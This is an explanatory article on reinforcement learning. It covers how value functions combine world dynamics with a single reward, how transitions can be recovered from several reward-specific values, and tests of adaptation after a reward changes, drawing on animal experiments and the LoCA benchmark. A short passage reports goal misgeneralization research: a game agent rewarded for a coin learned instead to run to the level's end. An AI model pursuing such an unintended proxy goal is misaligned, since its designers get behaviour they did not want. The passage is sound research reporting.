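# Can Reward Functions Be Separated from Goals? What Reinforcement Learning Keeps and Loses When It Learns for One Objective

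## What are rewards, goals and value functions?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward over time as large as possible. Engineers have used the method for robots, board games, online advertising and large language models. In each case someone has to supply a reward function, a rule that turns situations into rewards, to stand in for what they wanted the program to do.

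What an agent learns in this way depends on how its surroundings respond to its actions and on which outcomes earn reward. The usual mathematical description of the problem separates these two things, but the value function that many agents learn combines them. This matters when someone wants to use the same agent for a different purpose. It is also not obvious that the reward function is the same as the agent's goal, though people often speak of it that way.

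### The Markov decision process

Most of the theory uses a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, each a complete description of the situation at one moment, and a set of actions open to the agent. At each time step, the agent is in some state s and takes an action a, and the environment then moves to a next state s′ with transition probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier.

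The last part of the process is a reward function, R. In the version used in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), the reward may depend on the state alone, on the state and the action, or on the state, the action and the next state, but not on the longer history. The agent chooses actions using a policy, π, which gives an action (or a probability for each action) in every state.

Rewards arrive at different times, so the theory needs a way of adding them up. The return from step t is the sum

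$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. With γ below 1 the sum stays finite even if the agent never stops, provided the rewards are bounded, and a reward counts for less the later it comes. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, gives the example of a single reward of 1 under a discount of 0.99. An agent that needs 15 steps to reach it has a return of 0.86, and one that needs 17 steps has a return of 0.84.

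The choice of γ can have a much larger effect than those figures show. Murphy also describes a corridor of five states with a reward for entering the bottom one. If γ is 0, only the last step into the goal has any value. If γ is 1, moving up from the middle of the corridor has the same value as moving down, because the agent can still turn round later, so the values don't help it choose. A γ of 0.9 avoids both problems and favours the shortest path.

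A value function gives an agent's expected return. The state value V(s) is the expected return if the agent starts in state s and follows its policy from then on. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s, even if its policy would have chosen differently, and follows the policy afterwards. Every finite MDP has at least one optimal policy, one that does at least as well as any other from every state. The value functions of an optimal policy are written V* and Q*.

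Forecasts for neighbouring states have to agree with one another, and the Bellman equation expresses this agreement. In words, the value of an action equals the reward now plus the discounted value of the best the agent can do from wherever it lands, averaged over the places where it might land. In symbols:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

The value of a state is then the value of its best action. When γ is below 1, the optimal values are the equation's only solution, so a relation between one step and the next determines a sum over an infinite future. For any fixed policy, optimal or not, the same equation holds with the maximum replaced by an average over the policy's actions.

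### A grid with nine cells

A small example puts numbers to these definitions. Take a grid of three rows and three columns. The agent has five actions: up, down, left, right and stay. Every move succeeds, except that a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The discount is 0.9. The agent earns 1 for each step it spends in a target cell and 0 for each step elsewhere, and the run never ends. Each step counts for the cell in which the agent stands when it acts, so an agent that begins in a target cell collects its first reward at once. (Some textbooks pay the reward on arrival instead, which shifts the values and leaves the best actions as they were.)

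Suppose the target is the whole right-hand column, so the value depends only on the agent's column. An agent already in the target column does best to stay there, and its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. From the middle column, the best action is to move right. The agent gets no reward on that step and is in the target column on the next, so the value is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. From the left column, the agent needs one more step, so the value is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

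The same equation gives a value for every action:

| Action | Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| stay, up or down | 7.29 | 8.1 | 10 |
| left | 7.29 | 7.29 | 9.1 |

If the agent acts optimally afterwards, a wasted step in the middle column lowers the return from 9 to 8.1, and stepping out of the target column lowers it from 10 to 9.1. An agent that always picks among the five actions at random has much lower state values, about 1.8, 2.8 and 5.4 from left to right.

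### Learning the values, with and without a model

Someone who knows the transition probabilities and the reward function can find the optimal values by computation alone. One method, value iteration, starts from a guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Starting from 0 everywhere on the grid, the first pass gives the three columns the state values 0, 0 and 1. The second gives 0, 0.9 and 1.9, and the third gives 0.81, 1.71 and 2.71. By then every value is 7.29 too low, and each further pass shrinks the gap by a tenth. Murphy sets out the general result that one pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

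An agent usually knows neither P nor R and has to learn from experience. Q-learning does this without any attempt to work out P. The agent keeps an estimate of Q for every pair of state and action, 45 numbers on the grid. After each step it has a record of the state, the action, the reward r and the next state s′, and it adjusts one estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta \left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right)$$

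The step size η sets how far each update moves the estimate. Suppose all 45 estimates start at 0 and η is 0.5. The first move right from the middle column leaves its estimate at 0, since the step earns no reward and the estimates for the next cell are still 0. Staying in the target column then raises that action's estimate to 0.5. The next time the agent moves right from the middle column, the estimate for that move rises to 0.225. Information about the reward spreads backwards from the target, one cell at a time.

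The agent can learn only about actions it tries, so it commonly takes a random action every so often and otherwise the one with the highest estimated value. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the estimates converge to the optimal values. This guarantee applies to tables like this one, but Murphy warns that Q-learning may diverge when an approximation, such as a neural network, replaces the table.

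Q-learning is a model-free method because the agent learns the value of its actions without learning to predict what will happen next. Methods that adjust the policy directly towards higher returns are also model-free. A model-based agent uses its experience to estimate P and R, then computes a policy from those estimates or uses them to search ahead. The part that predicts the next state is called a world model. Murphy's main argument for the model-based approach is that it needs less experience. Model-free methods may need a very large number of interactions to find a good policy, which is a serious problem when each interaction takes place on a real machine. The risk of the model-based approach is that errors in the model carry over into the agent's plans.

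Q is popular partly because it lets an agent choose an action without knowing the transition probabilities. The agent just looks up the largest entry for its current state. If it had only V, it would need to know where each action leads to compare its options.

### Where the problem divides and where Q does not

An MDP consists of a controlled Markov process and an objective. The controlled Markov process includes the states, actions and transition probabilities, but no reward. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines it as an MDP without a reward or discount factor, whereas *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* mentions only the reward as missing.

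The discount can reasonably be treated as part of either the objective or the environment. Murphy describes γ as a choice for the designer, just like the reward function, which would make it part of the objective. But Murphy also offers a reading in which 1 − γ is the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, which would make it a fact about the environment. On the grid, the run never ends, so the discount is part of the objective.

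The controlled Markov process of the grid is a list of 45 entries, one next cell for each combination of cell and action. The objective is a list of nine rewards and the number 0.9. Moving the target from the right-hand column to the bottom-left corner changes four of the nine rewards and none of the 45 transitions. *World Value Functions* (Nangue Tasse, Rosman and James, 2022) studies agents with several tasks in one world, where the tasks share states, actions and dynamics but differ in their rewards. The paper notes that an ordinary value function is tied to one reward function, and hence to one task.

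The entries of the Q table show how the tie comes about. The value of moving right from the left column is 8.1, or 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, where the two factors of 0.9 reflect a distance of two steps and the 10 is the value of a stream of rewards. A cell that gave a reward of 0.81 per step to an agent that stayed there would also have the value 8.1. Each value combines the layout of the world and the position of the target, and how much each contributed cannot be recovered from the value alone. Nor does the value contain any information about facts that make no difference to the return.

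### Two questions, and three meanings of "goal"

Can an agent store what it has learned about the world in a form that doesn't depend on any objective, and still act well once it is given one? *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) studies a demanding version of this problem, in which the learner explores for a number of episodes without seeing any reward. It must then produce a rule that maps a reward function to a policy whose expected reward is within a small margin of the best possible. The same exploration has to work for every valid reward function at once. A world model is an obvious thing to store, but the agent then has to do more computation after it receives the reward function.

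The other question, about meaning, is whether a reward function is itself the goal or only a notation for writing goals down. The reward hypothesis ties the two closely together by holding that all goals amount to maximising an expected sum of rewards, but even on the grid, different reward functions can express the same goal. Raising the reward per step in the target column from 1 to 2 doubles the state values to 16.2, 18 and 20. Adding 1 to the reward in every cell adds 10 to each value. Neither change affects which actions are best. If the goal is to be in the right-hand column as much as possible, all of these reward functions express it equally well, so it would be odd to call one of them the goal itself.

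Whether an agent stores knowledge separately from its objective is a different question from whether its reward matches what its designer wanted. An agent might have a perfect map of its world, independent of any objective, but receive a reward that doesn't match what its designer wanted, while another might have a reward that matches exactly but store only the Q table for that reward.

Discussions of both questions easily become confused because "goal" has at least three meanings in this literature. One is the designer's goal, which is what a person wants to happen. It may never have been written down, and the reward function is an attempt to express it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the term "goal misspecification" for attempts that go wrong, often because the specification leaves something out.

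The goal given to the agent as input is data. Murphy defines a goal-conditioned MDP as one where the reward is 1 when the state equals a target g and 0 otherwise, and the policy takes both the state and g as inputs. On the grid, g could be any of the nine cells, and a user could change it between runs.

Observers infer the goal an agent actually pursues from its behaviour. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes an agent that was rewarded if and only if it collected a coin in a video game. The agent learned to go to the end of the level, which also got it the coin during training but not afterwards. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) distinguishes such failures from incompetence, because the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

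*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the training reward the "intended objective", and the different reward that the agent appears to optimise in a changed environment the "behavioral objective". Calling the training reward "intended" assumes that it matches what the designer wanted. That is reasonable for the coin, but wrong wherever the reward leaves out part of what the designer wanted, so the designer's goal and the training reward need separate names.

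A designer might want a robot on the grid to wait at the charging points, which happen to be in the right-hand column. If the robot takes an input, that input specifies a particular cell. A robot that has only encountered chargers on the right may have learned to go right instead of to the chargers. The two behaviors look the same until someone moves the chargers.

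## What does a value function forget when it is fitted to one reward?

Suppose someone rewires the controls of the nine-cell grid so that "up" moves the agent down and "down" moves it up. With the right-hand column as the target, the Q table doesn't change, so nobody could tell from it which wiring the grid has. In each cell of the middle column, up, down and stay have the value 8.1 under either wiring, because all three leave the agent in the middle column, where the state value is 9, and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The three actions also share a single value in the left column (7.29) and in the right column (10).

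This does no harm while the target stays where it is. If the target moves to the top row, the best possible returns are 10 from the top row, 9 from the middle row and 8.1 from the bottom row. An agent that goes on moving right never changes row, so from the bottom row it earns 0 instead of 8.1. The old table can't help it do better, because a better policy has to go up and the table doesn't show which action does that. (Right, stay, up and down have equal values in the right-hand column, so an agent that breaks ties at random might drift into the top row, but only by luck.)

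The Q table has 45 entries, while describing the transitions of an arbitrary world with nine cells and five actions takes 360 free numbers. Each of the 45 pairs of cell and action has nine transition probabilities, of which eight are free because the nine must sum to 1. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) gives the general count as (|S| − 1)|S||A|, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions.

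Someone who knows the rewards can get 45 equations from the table, which leaves 315 numbers undetermined. Probabilities can't be negative, which determines some of these. For instance, an action with an expected next value of 10 must always lead to the right-hand column, because no cell has a higher value. That still leaves 165 undetermined. Even someone who knows that every move has a fixed result can work out only which column each action leads to. With three possible rows for each of the 45 moves, about 3 × 10²¹ different grids fit the same table.

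### How more rewards restore the transitions

The Bellman equation normally takes the transitions as given and determines the values. It can also run the other way. For a known reward function R_g, where g labels the target, the equation rearranges to

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_g(s') = \frac{Q_g(s,a) - R_g(s)}{\gamma}$$

The right-hand side comes from the Q table and the reward function, and V_g for each cell is the largest Q entry in that cell. The only unknowns are the nine probabilities for the chosen cell and action, and each reward function gives one linear equation in those probabilities.

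We can learn a separate Q table for each of nine targets, one per cell. The value of a cell is then 10 × 0.9^d, where d is the number of steps to the target. These tables are enough to detect the rewired controls. If the target is the top-middle cell, moving up from the centre reaches it at once, so that action's value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Moving down leaves the agent two steps away, so that action's value is 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. Under the other wiring, the two values are swapped.

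The nine tables give nine equations for nine unknown probabilities. These equations have exactly one solution because none of the value functions is a weighted sum of the others. The tables therefore determine every transition, and would even if the moves had random results. Eight targets would be enough, since the probabilities must also sum to 1.

In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) prove results of this kind for a wide range of environments. They write the equations as MP = Q, where the matrix M has a row for each goal and a column for each possible next state. The equations have a unique solution for the transitions if the columns of M are linearly independent. Their method, P-learning, starts with a guess at the transitions and adjusts it until the Bellman equation holds for the agent's fixed Q-values. Where the equations don't fully determine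 the transitions, the answer depends on the starting guess. If P-learning were given only the right-hand-column table, much of the layout of the grid it returned would come from that guess.

Recovering the probabilities requires knowing the reward functions, the discount and the policy that the values belong to. The value functions must be linearly independent, so a target whose values are a linear combination of the existing ones adds no information. The values must also be exact or nearly exact. On the grid with nine targets, an error of 0.01 in a single Q entry can shift the nine recovered probabilities by about 0.4 in total, because neighbouring targets have such similar value functions.

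Much less information is enough in a world without randomness. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, looks for the next state whose value matches the right-hand side of the equation above. One value function is enough if no two states have the same value. With a discount of 0.9, the method tolerates errors of up to roughly a quarter of the smallest gap between two values. The right-hand-column table fails because its nine cells share only three values, but Adamczyk points out that several value functions can narrow down the candidates. On the grid, the right-hand-column table gives the next cell's column and a table for the top row gives its row, so the two tables determine all 45 moves.

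Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite world without randomness, almost any single reward function is enough to recover the transitions. The exceptions include many of the rewards people write, such as 1 in the target and 0 everywhere else. Adding a little random noise to each state's reward makes the transitions recoverable with probability 1. Learning more about the same reward doesn't always help. For every number of states from four upwards, some worlds have transitions that can't be determined even from the values of all policies at all discount factors.

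### When a wrong model is good enough

Some researchers aim to leave out such detail, at least in agents that learn a model and plan with it. Grimm and colleagues call two models value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions on the states, if they give the same Bellman updates for every policy and function in those sets. A Bellman update applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation once, for a fixed policy. The grid with exchanged controls is value equivalent to the original for every policy and for every function that depends only on the column.

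Adding policies or functions to the sets can only shrink the class of equivalent models. With m independent policies and k independent functions, the number of free dimensions is at most |S|(|S||A| − mk). On the grid, with the five policies that each repeat one action for ever, each new independent function lowers this limit by 45. By the same arithmetic as with the nine targets, nine functions bring it to zero, which leaves only the true transitions.

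The paper recommends stopping well before that point, because any real agent has limited memory and computation. A model fitted to predict every transition uses much of its capacity on details that make no difference to planning. For the right-hand-column target, a model with three states, one per column, gives all the correct optimal values with 30 free probabilities instead of 360. Maximum likelihood, the usual method of fitting a model, selects the transition probabilities that make the observed data most probable, regardless of the model's purpose. Grimm and colleagues prove that this method can miss a model that gives exact updates, even when the agent can represent one.

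They tested the idea by collecting data with random actions, fitting models by both methods, planning with each model and running the resulting policy in the real environment. In a four-room maze and a simple game called catch, the value-equivalent models did better in every setting, especially when model capacity was limited. The value-equivalent models also did better in cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and the models were neural networks.

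*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the requirement. A model must give the right value function for each policy in the set, but it need not give the right update for any other function. The exchanged controls fail this test if the set includes all policies. For example, a policy that moves up in the lower two rows and right in the top row returns 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.56 from the bottom-left corner of the real grid. On the rewired grid, it pushes against the bottom wall for ever and earns 0.

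Even so, many wrong models generally pass. One model fitted to a four-room maze allowed many diagonal moves that were impossible in the real maze, but it still gave every policy its correct value because the errors cancelled out. A model can also be completely wrong about features that never affect the values, such as the background of an image. The paper proves that the best policy in any model that passes is also the best policy in the real environment.

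This guarantee covers only the reward the model was built for. Errors that don't affect planning under one reward can matter a great deal under another. An agent that tried to reach the top row by planning with the exchanged controls would choose "down" in the bottom row, and on the real grid it would stay where it is.

In *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) argue for discarding detail in terms of lossy compression. In their example, an agent acts in many worlds at once, and the rewards in the nth world are at most 1/n. Learning about every world would take enormous effort, and the later ones contribute very little. The agent does better to set a limit on error and learn the simplest model that stays within it. They also doubt that a physical machine could realistically learn everything, since it would first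 have to work out a good deal of physics.

The capacity argument is persuasive for an agent with one fixed task, but it assumes that fitting a model to values produces the right values. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) show that the usual training losses, including the one used to train the game-playing program MuZero, don't always recover the correct model and value function, and they propose corrections.

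### Representations that survive a change of reward

An agent can also lose detail by treating different states as the same. *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* (Lehnert, Littman and Frank, 2020) compares two ways of grouping states on a three-by-three grid. This grid differs from the earlier nine-cell grid only in that it has no "stay" action and the agent gets the reward when it enters the right-hand column.

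A reward-maximising representation keeps just enough information to find the best policy. In the nine-cell grid, moving right is always best, so all the cells can go into one group. A reward-predictive representation keeps enough to predict the rewards that will follow from any starting state and any sequence of actions, which here takes three groups, one for each column. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2019) also describes value-predictive representations, which keep enough to predict the values of one particular policy. Grouping by column is also value-predictive for a policy that moves at random, but unlike a reward-predictive grouping, a value-predictive one generally depends on the policy.

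The difference matters when the target moves. In *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021) describe a target that shifts from the right-hand column to the middle one. On the nine-cell grid, an agent that can tell the columns apart can then earn 9, 10 and 9 in the left, middle and right columns. An agent with a single group must act the same way in every column. If it keeps moving right, it earns 0.9, 1 and 0.

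Lehnert and colleagues first tested the two kinds of representation without any learning algorithm. They went through all 21,147 ways of grouping nine states and scored each grouping on one task, once by the reward it earned and once by its errors in predicting rewards. They then tested the top 5% by each score on other tasks. These included column worlds, 100 randomly generated problems with a common hidden grouping, and small mazes with different walls and targets. In all of them, the groupings chosen for prediction earned more reward on average. The advantage shrank in the mazes when the researchers allowed only three groups, since an agent in a maze needs to know where it is.

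In the next experiment, an agent was given 20 tasks in a row, each with one of two hidden groupings. When it chose representations by how well they predicted reward, it found the two groupings and reused them. When it instead chose them by how much reward it earned using them, it needed at least four or five representations to perform optimally, and in some settings it stored a new one for almost every task.

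Both experiments gave the agent, or the people scoring it, more information than a learner would have, so the researchers also tested agents that had to learn by trial and error in 10 × 10 mazes. The state included an irrelevant feature, such as a light that switched on and off. The reward-predictive agent learned to ignore this feature and was faster from the third of five tasks onwards, even when the maze was a mirror image of the earlier one. The reward-maximising agent reused a representation only on the third task, which was identical to the first. In a final test, agents learned to play one guitar scale and then another. The reward-predictive agent had learned which positions on the fretboard produce the same note, and could play the second scale correctly after ten attempts. *Reward-Predictive Clustering* (Lehnert, Frank and Littman, 2022) later extended the approach to deep neural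 networks with images as input.

These results are strong evidence that predicting rewards preserves more than maximising them does. But the representation still comes from a particular reward. The 2020 paper acknowledges that grouping cells by column does not help with tasks arranged in rows. If the target moves to the top row, for example, the groups are useless because each contains one cell from every row.

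### Three causes of lost information

In the example of the exchanged controls, the agent cannot use its Q table for the right-hand column to tell which action leads up. The table is already exact and complete, so more training or a larger network would only reproduce it. The agent needs values for other rewards or a direct record of its transitions.

A neural network may also drop information that the values contain. The Q table separates the three columns, but a small network trained to find the best action could treat all nine cells alike and still move right every time. More capacity can help. When Letcher and colleagues varied the width and depth of networks that controlled a simulated robot arm, the networks that earned more reward also contained more accurate implicit models. The rank correlation between reward and model error was −0.98.

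A network can store more or less information internally than its output requires. Its hidden layers might track the row even though the row makes no difference to any value. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) notes reports of map-like structures inside navigation agents that had no explicit model. Such findings are consistent with the grid calculations, which concern only what someone can infer from the values.

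Finally, the agent may never have visited the relevant states. Suppose it always starts in the top-left corner and soon learns to run along the top row. If it never enters the bottom row, the 15 Q entries there keep their initial values. Those entries are wrong, and neither a larger network nor a longer list of targets would correct them without new experience. Lehnert and colleagues (2022) point out that an agent's predictions about where it will go stop being useful under a new reward if the old task seldom took it near that reward. The agent then has to relearn them from scratch.

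### What trained agents' values contain

Experiments with P-learning suggest that value functions often contain more information about the world than the theory can guarantee. Letcher and colleagues recovered transitions almost perfectly from agents in a four-room maze. One goal was enough when moves had fixed results, four when wind sometimes blew the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported.

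The result for the robot arm was more surprising. Its agent trained on only four goals, all fingertip positions, and its Q-values were not very accurate, with a normalised error of 0.57. The recovered model's error was about 0.0001. The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model. These came close to the best possible result on goals unlike any in the original training, including one that required particular joint speeds. The arm moves without randomness, which is the easier case in theory. Nobody has yet tested the method on very large finite environments.

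In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied an agent trained on a single reward in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements in an episode, and gains or loses 0.1 as its health changes. The researchers altered one detail of a situation at a time and checked how the estimated value changed.

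Collecting a diamond in Crafter requires an iron pickaxe. In 95.6% of cases, the network's value estimate was highest when the scene contained a diamond and the agent had the pickaxe. If the network had merely associated diamonds with reward, adding a diamond would have raised the estimate whether or not the agent had the pickaxe. A similar test for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, succeeded in 87.7% of cases, and one that compared ripe with unripe plants succeeded in 99.3%. Nearby water also raised the estimate more when the agent was thirsty and in poor health.

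The paper concludes that the value function forms a world model, but its tests support a narrower claim. Every rule tested affects the agent's reward, so an accurate value function has to reflect it. The tests don't show that the values contain enough information to recover the rest of Crafter's transitions. Crafter's reward also covers 22 achievements and changes in health, which makes it much richer than the grid's reward, so one would expect Crafter's values to reveal more.

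The same study gives some evidence about unvisited states. Before the agent had completed an achievement, its scores on the matching test could be erratic, and they rose once it began to succeed. The reward also affected how far the agent progressed. In 69% of 10,000 episodes, the agent died by walking into lava, often when it was short of food, water or energy. Dying initially carried no penalty. After the researchers added a penalty of 2, the agent stopped walking into lava and became much better at the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a plant.

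## What happens to a trained agent when its reward changes?

One way to find out what an agent has stored is to change the reward and watch what the agent does next. Psychologists did this with rats long before anyone did it with software, and the main software test is modeled on their experiments.

### Rats in mazes and at levers

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik ran rats through a maze once a day. Some rats found food at the end every time. Another group found none until day 11. On day 12 these rats did as well as the ones that had found food every day, according to Macmillan's textbook summary, *Latent learning of a maze*. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had already learned the layout of the maze but didn't use it until there was something to gain, a phenomenon psychologists call latent learning.

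The Q-learning agent from the nine-cell grid could not have done the same. The first meal would raise only its estimate for the last step before the food, so on day 12 it would still have no preference between actions in most of the maze.

*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) reviews experiments that challenged a view once held by many psychologists, that reward simply strengthens the link between a situation and a response. In one experiment, thirsty rats pressed a lever for either water or a sodium solution. When the rats later ran short of salt, those that had worked for the sodium solution pressed more, even though the lever no longer delivered anything. They had learned about the salt when it made no difference to them. A value function fitted only to thirst would not contain that information.

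The benefit of unrewarded experience depends on what the animal does during it. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) discusses an experiment by Karn and Munn, who prepared groups of rats for a maze in different ways. Some only got used to confinement, while others explored for five days and ended each trial at the empty spot where food would later appear. The type of preparation significantly affected later learning.

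Rats may also have a less complete map than Tolman believed. He and his colleagues trained 56 rats to reach food by a winding path, then tested whether they would pick a direct route when the familiar one was blocked. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026), a meta-analysis of this kind of experiment, finds that the original result replicates poorly and reports little evidence of shortcuts.

Latent learning concerns a reward that appears, but a reward can also lose its value. Adams and Dickinson (1981) studied this case in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. They then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and the other an aversion to the free food. The first group pressed the lever less. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) explain in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation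 on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* that the aversion to the earned food came from an injection of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill after they ate the sucrose pellets they had worked for.

The lever delivered no food during the test, so the rats couldn't have learned to press less by pressing it and getting food they now disliked. A general loss of appetite can't explain the result either, since both groups had aversions of similar strength. The rats must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food.

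Dolan and Dayan call behaviour goal-directed if it depends both on knowing what an action leads to and on wanting that outcome now. A habit comes from past rewards and persists even when the animal no longer wants the outcome. The two correspond roughly to model-based and model-free reinforcement learning. If an animal learns to press a lever for food pellets and later acquires an aversion to them away from the lever, the Q-table entry for pressing doesn't change, because it reflects the pellets that followed earlier presses.

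Rats tend to move from goal-directed behaviour to habit after long training. Damage to one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, keeps their behaviour goal-directed, while damage to another part makes habits appear early. This suggests that the two kinds of control rely on partly separate circuits. Producing habits in people through long training has proved harder, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five failed attempts.

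Even a goal-directed animal may not apply a reward's new value to all its actions at once. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for sucrose, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Half fell ill straight after drinking the sucrose, and half fell ill six hours later. In a test without sucrose the next day, the rats that had fallen ill straight away performed the second action less than the others did, but performed the first just as much. In a further experiment, rats that tasted the sucrose again after the illness cut back on the first action too. Software agents can also adjust later actions before earlier ones, though not necessarily for the same reason.

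### The Local Change Adaptation test

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, turned these ideas into a test for software agents called Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA. Episodes can end in two places, T1 and T2, on opposite sides of the environment. The reward is 4 at T1, 2 at T2 and 0 everywhere else. The discount factor is close to 1, so from nearly everywhere the best policy is to head for T1. Once the agent enters a zone around T1, it cannot leave.

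The test has three phases:

1. The agent trains on these rewards until its learning has settled.
2. The reward at T1 falls from 4 to 1. Every episode now starts inside the zone around T1, so the agent experiences the new reward but sees nothing of the rest of the environment. Nobody tells it that the task has changed.
3. The agent trains on the new rewards with access to the whole environment.

Only one reward has changed, but the best policy from everywhere outside the zone is now to go to T2. An agent that still knows the layout of the environment could work this out in the second phase without exploring it again.

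A numerical example on the nine-cell grid shows the difficulty. Suppose the left column gives a reward of 2 per step, the middle column 0 and the right column 4, and the agent can never leave the right column. With a discount of 0.9, the best values from left to right are 34.4, 36 and 40, and the agent should always move right. If the right column's reward then drops to 1, the best values are 20, 18 and 10, and the agent should go to the left column and stay there.

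A Q-learning agent confined to the right column would correct the 15 entries for that column and leave the other 30 unchanged. In the middle column, its table would still give 36 for moving right and 30.96 for moving left, so it would keep moving right and earn 9 from there, half of what it could have earned. An agent with an accurate model could change the reward for the right column and recompute the rest.

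Van Seijen and colleagues scored agents in the third phase. They paused training at regular intervals, started the agent about halfway between T1 and T2, and recorded the fraction of runs that reached T2 within a time limit. The LoCA regret adds up the failures:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta$$

Here f_i is the fraction of successful runs at the i-th check and Δ is the number of training steps between checks. An agent that goes to T2 from the start of the phase has a regret of 0.

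The researchers compared several methods on a 25-by-4 grid. Sarsa(λ) is a model-free method related to Q-learning. The model-based agents learned a tabular model of transitions and rewards. To imitate a poor representation, the researchers added an irrelevant random variable to the state used by one model-based agent, which made the number of states five times as large. The table gives the regret in thousands of training steps.

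| Method | New task from scratch | After the first two phases |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 68.25 | 39.52 |
| Sarsa(λ) | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Model with full planning | 7.29 | 0 |
| Model with full planning, five times as many states | 32.98 | 0 |
| Model with one value update per step, for the current state | 10.25 | 1.72 |

Sarsa(λ) and the planner with the enlarged state learned the new task from scratch at about the same speed. After the first two phases, however, the planner needed no further training, while Sarsa(λ) needed a lot. How fast an agent learns a single task is therefore weak evidence of whether it has knowledge it can reuse.

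The contrast was even clearer in an experiment with models that predict several steps ahead. When learning from scratch, a five-step model had lower regret than a one-step model (34.51 against 42.98). After the first two phases, the five-step model's regret was 34.77, while the one-step model's was 1.68. Predicting further ahead sped up learning on one task but badly damaged the agent's ability to adapt.

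### Why a planner can fail to adapt

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler score for the test. Once an agent can explore everywhere again, almost any learning method will eventually find T2, and how quickly it does so depends on many things besides its model. Wan and colleagues therefore measured the agent's average return during the second phase, from starting points all over the environment, and compared it with the best possible return. An agent counts as adaptive if it does nearly as well as possible in both of the first two phases, but not if it succeeds only in the first.

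Three model-based agents took this test on a grid where a quarter of the moves went in a random direction. All three used tables and performed similarly in the first phase, but only one found the new best policy in the second. That agent had a one-step model and updated the values of states picked at random from the whole grid. It was stuck near T1, but its planning could carry the new information to states it had not visited for a long time.

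Another agent had the same model but updated only the value of the state it was in. On the nine-cell grid, this agent would learn that the right column is now worth 10, but keep the old values of 34.4 for the left column and 36 for the middle. Looking one step ahead from the middle column, it would calculate 9 for moving right, 30.96 for moving left and 32.4 for staying. So it would stay in the middle and earn nothing. Wan and colleagues saw similar behavior in their experiment, where the agent mostly moved back and forth without reaching either terminal state. Sarsa(λ) did better because it kept going to T1 and collected the reward of 1.

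The remaining agent updated values all over the grid, but its model predicted two steps ahead. The model took the first action as an input, while the second came from whatever policy the agent followed during training, so the old reward shaped the model through that policy. On the nine-cell grid, an agent trained to move right would have learned that stepping left from the middle column puts it back in the middle two steps later. Leaving aside exploratory moves, no entry in its model would predict the left column, which is now the best place to be.

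These are the first two of four failure modes that Wan and colleagues identified. The first may partly explain an earlier result for MuZero, which learns its model and its values together. Van Seijen and colleagues had tested MuZero on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, with an extra terminal state at the bottom. Its best LoCA regret was 2.24, compared with 7.30 for the model-free method Sarsa(λ). An ideal planner would have scored 0, so MuZero fell short even on this very simple task. Since the score comes from the third phase, the gap between the two methods is a poor guide to how much better MuZero's model is.

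### Old data and forgotten rewards

The other two failure modes appeared when Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn world models from images. PlaNet uses its model to search for good sequences of actions, while DreamerV2 uses its model to generate experience for training a policy. Both agents controlled a simulated arm with two joints and earned reward for keeping its tip on either of two targets. Both learned the task in the first phase but failed to adapt in the second.

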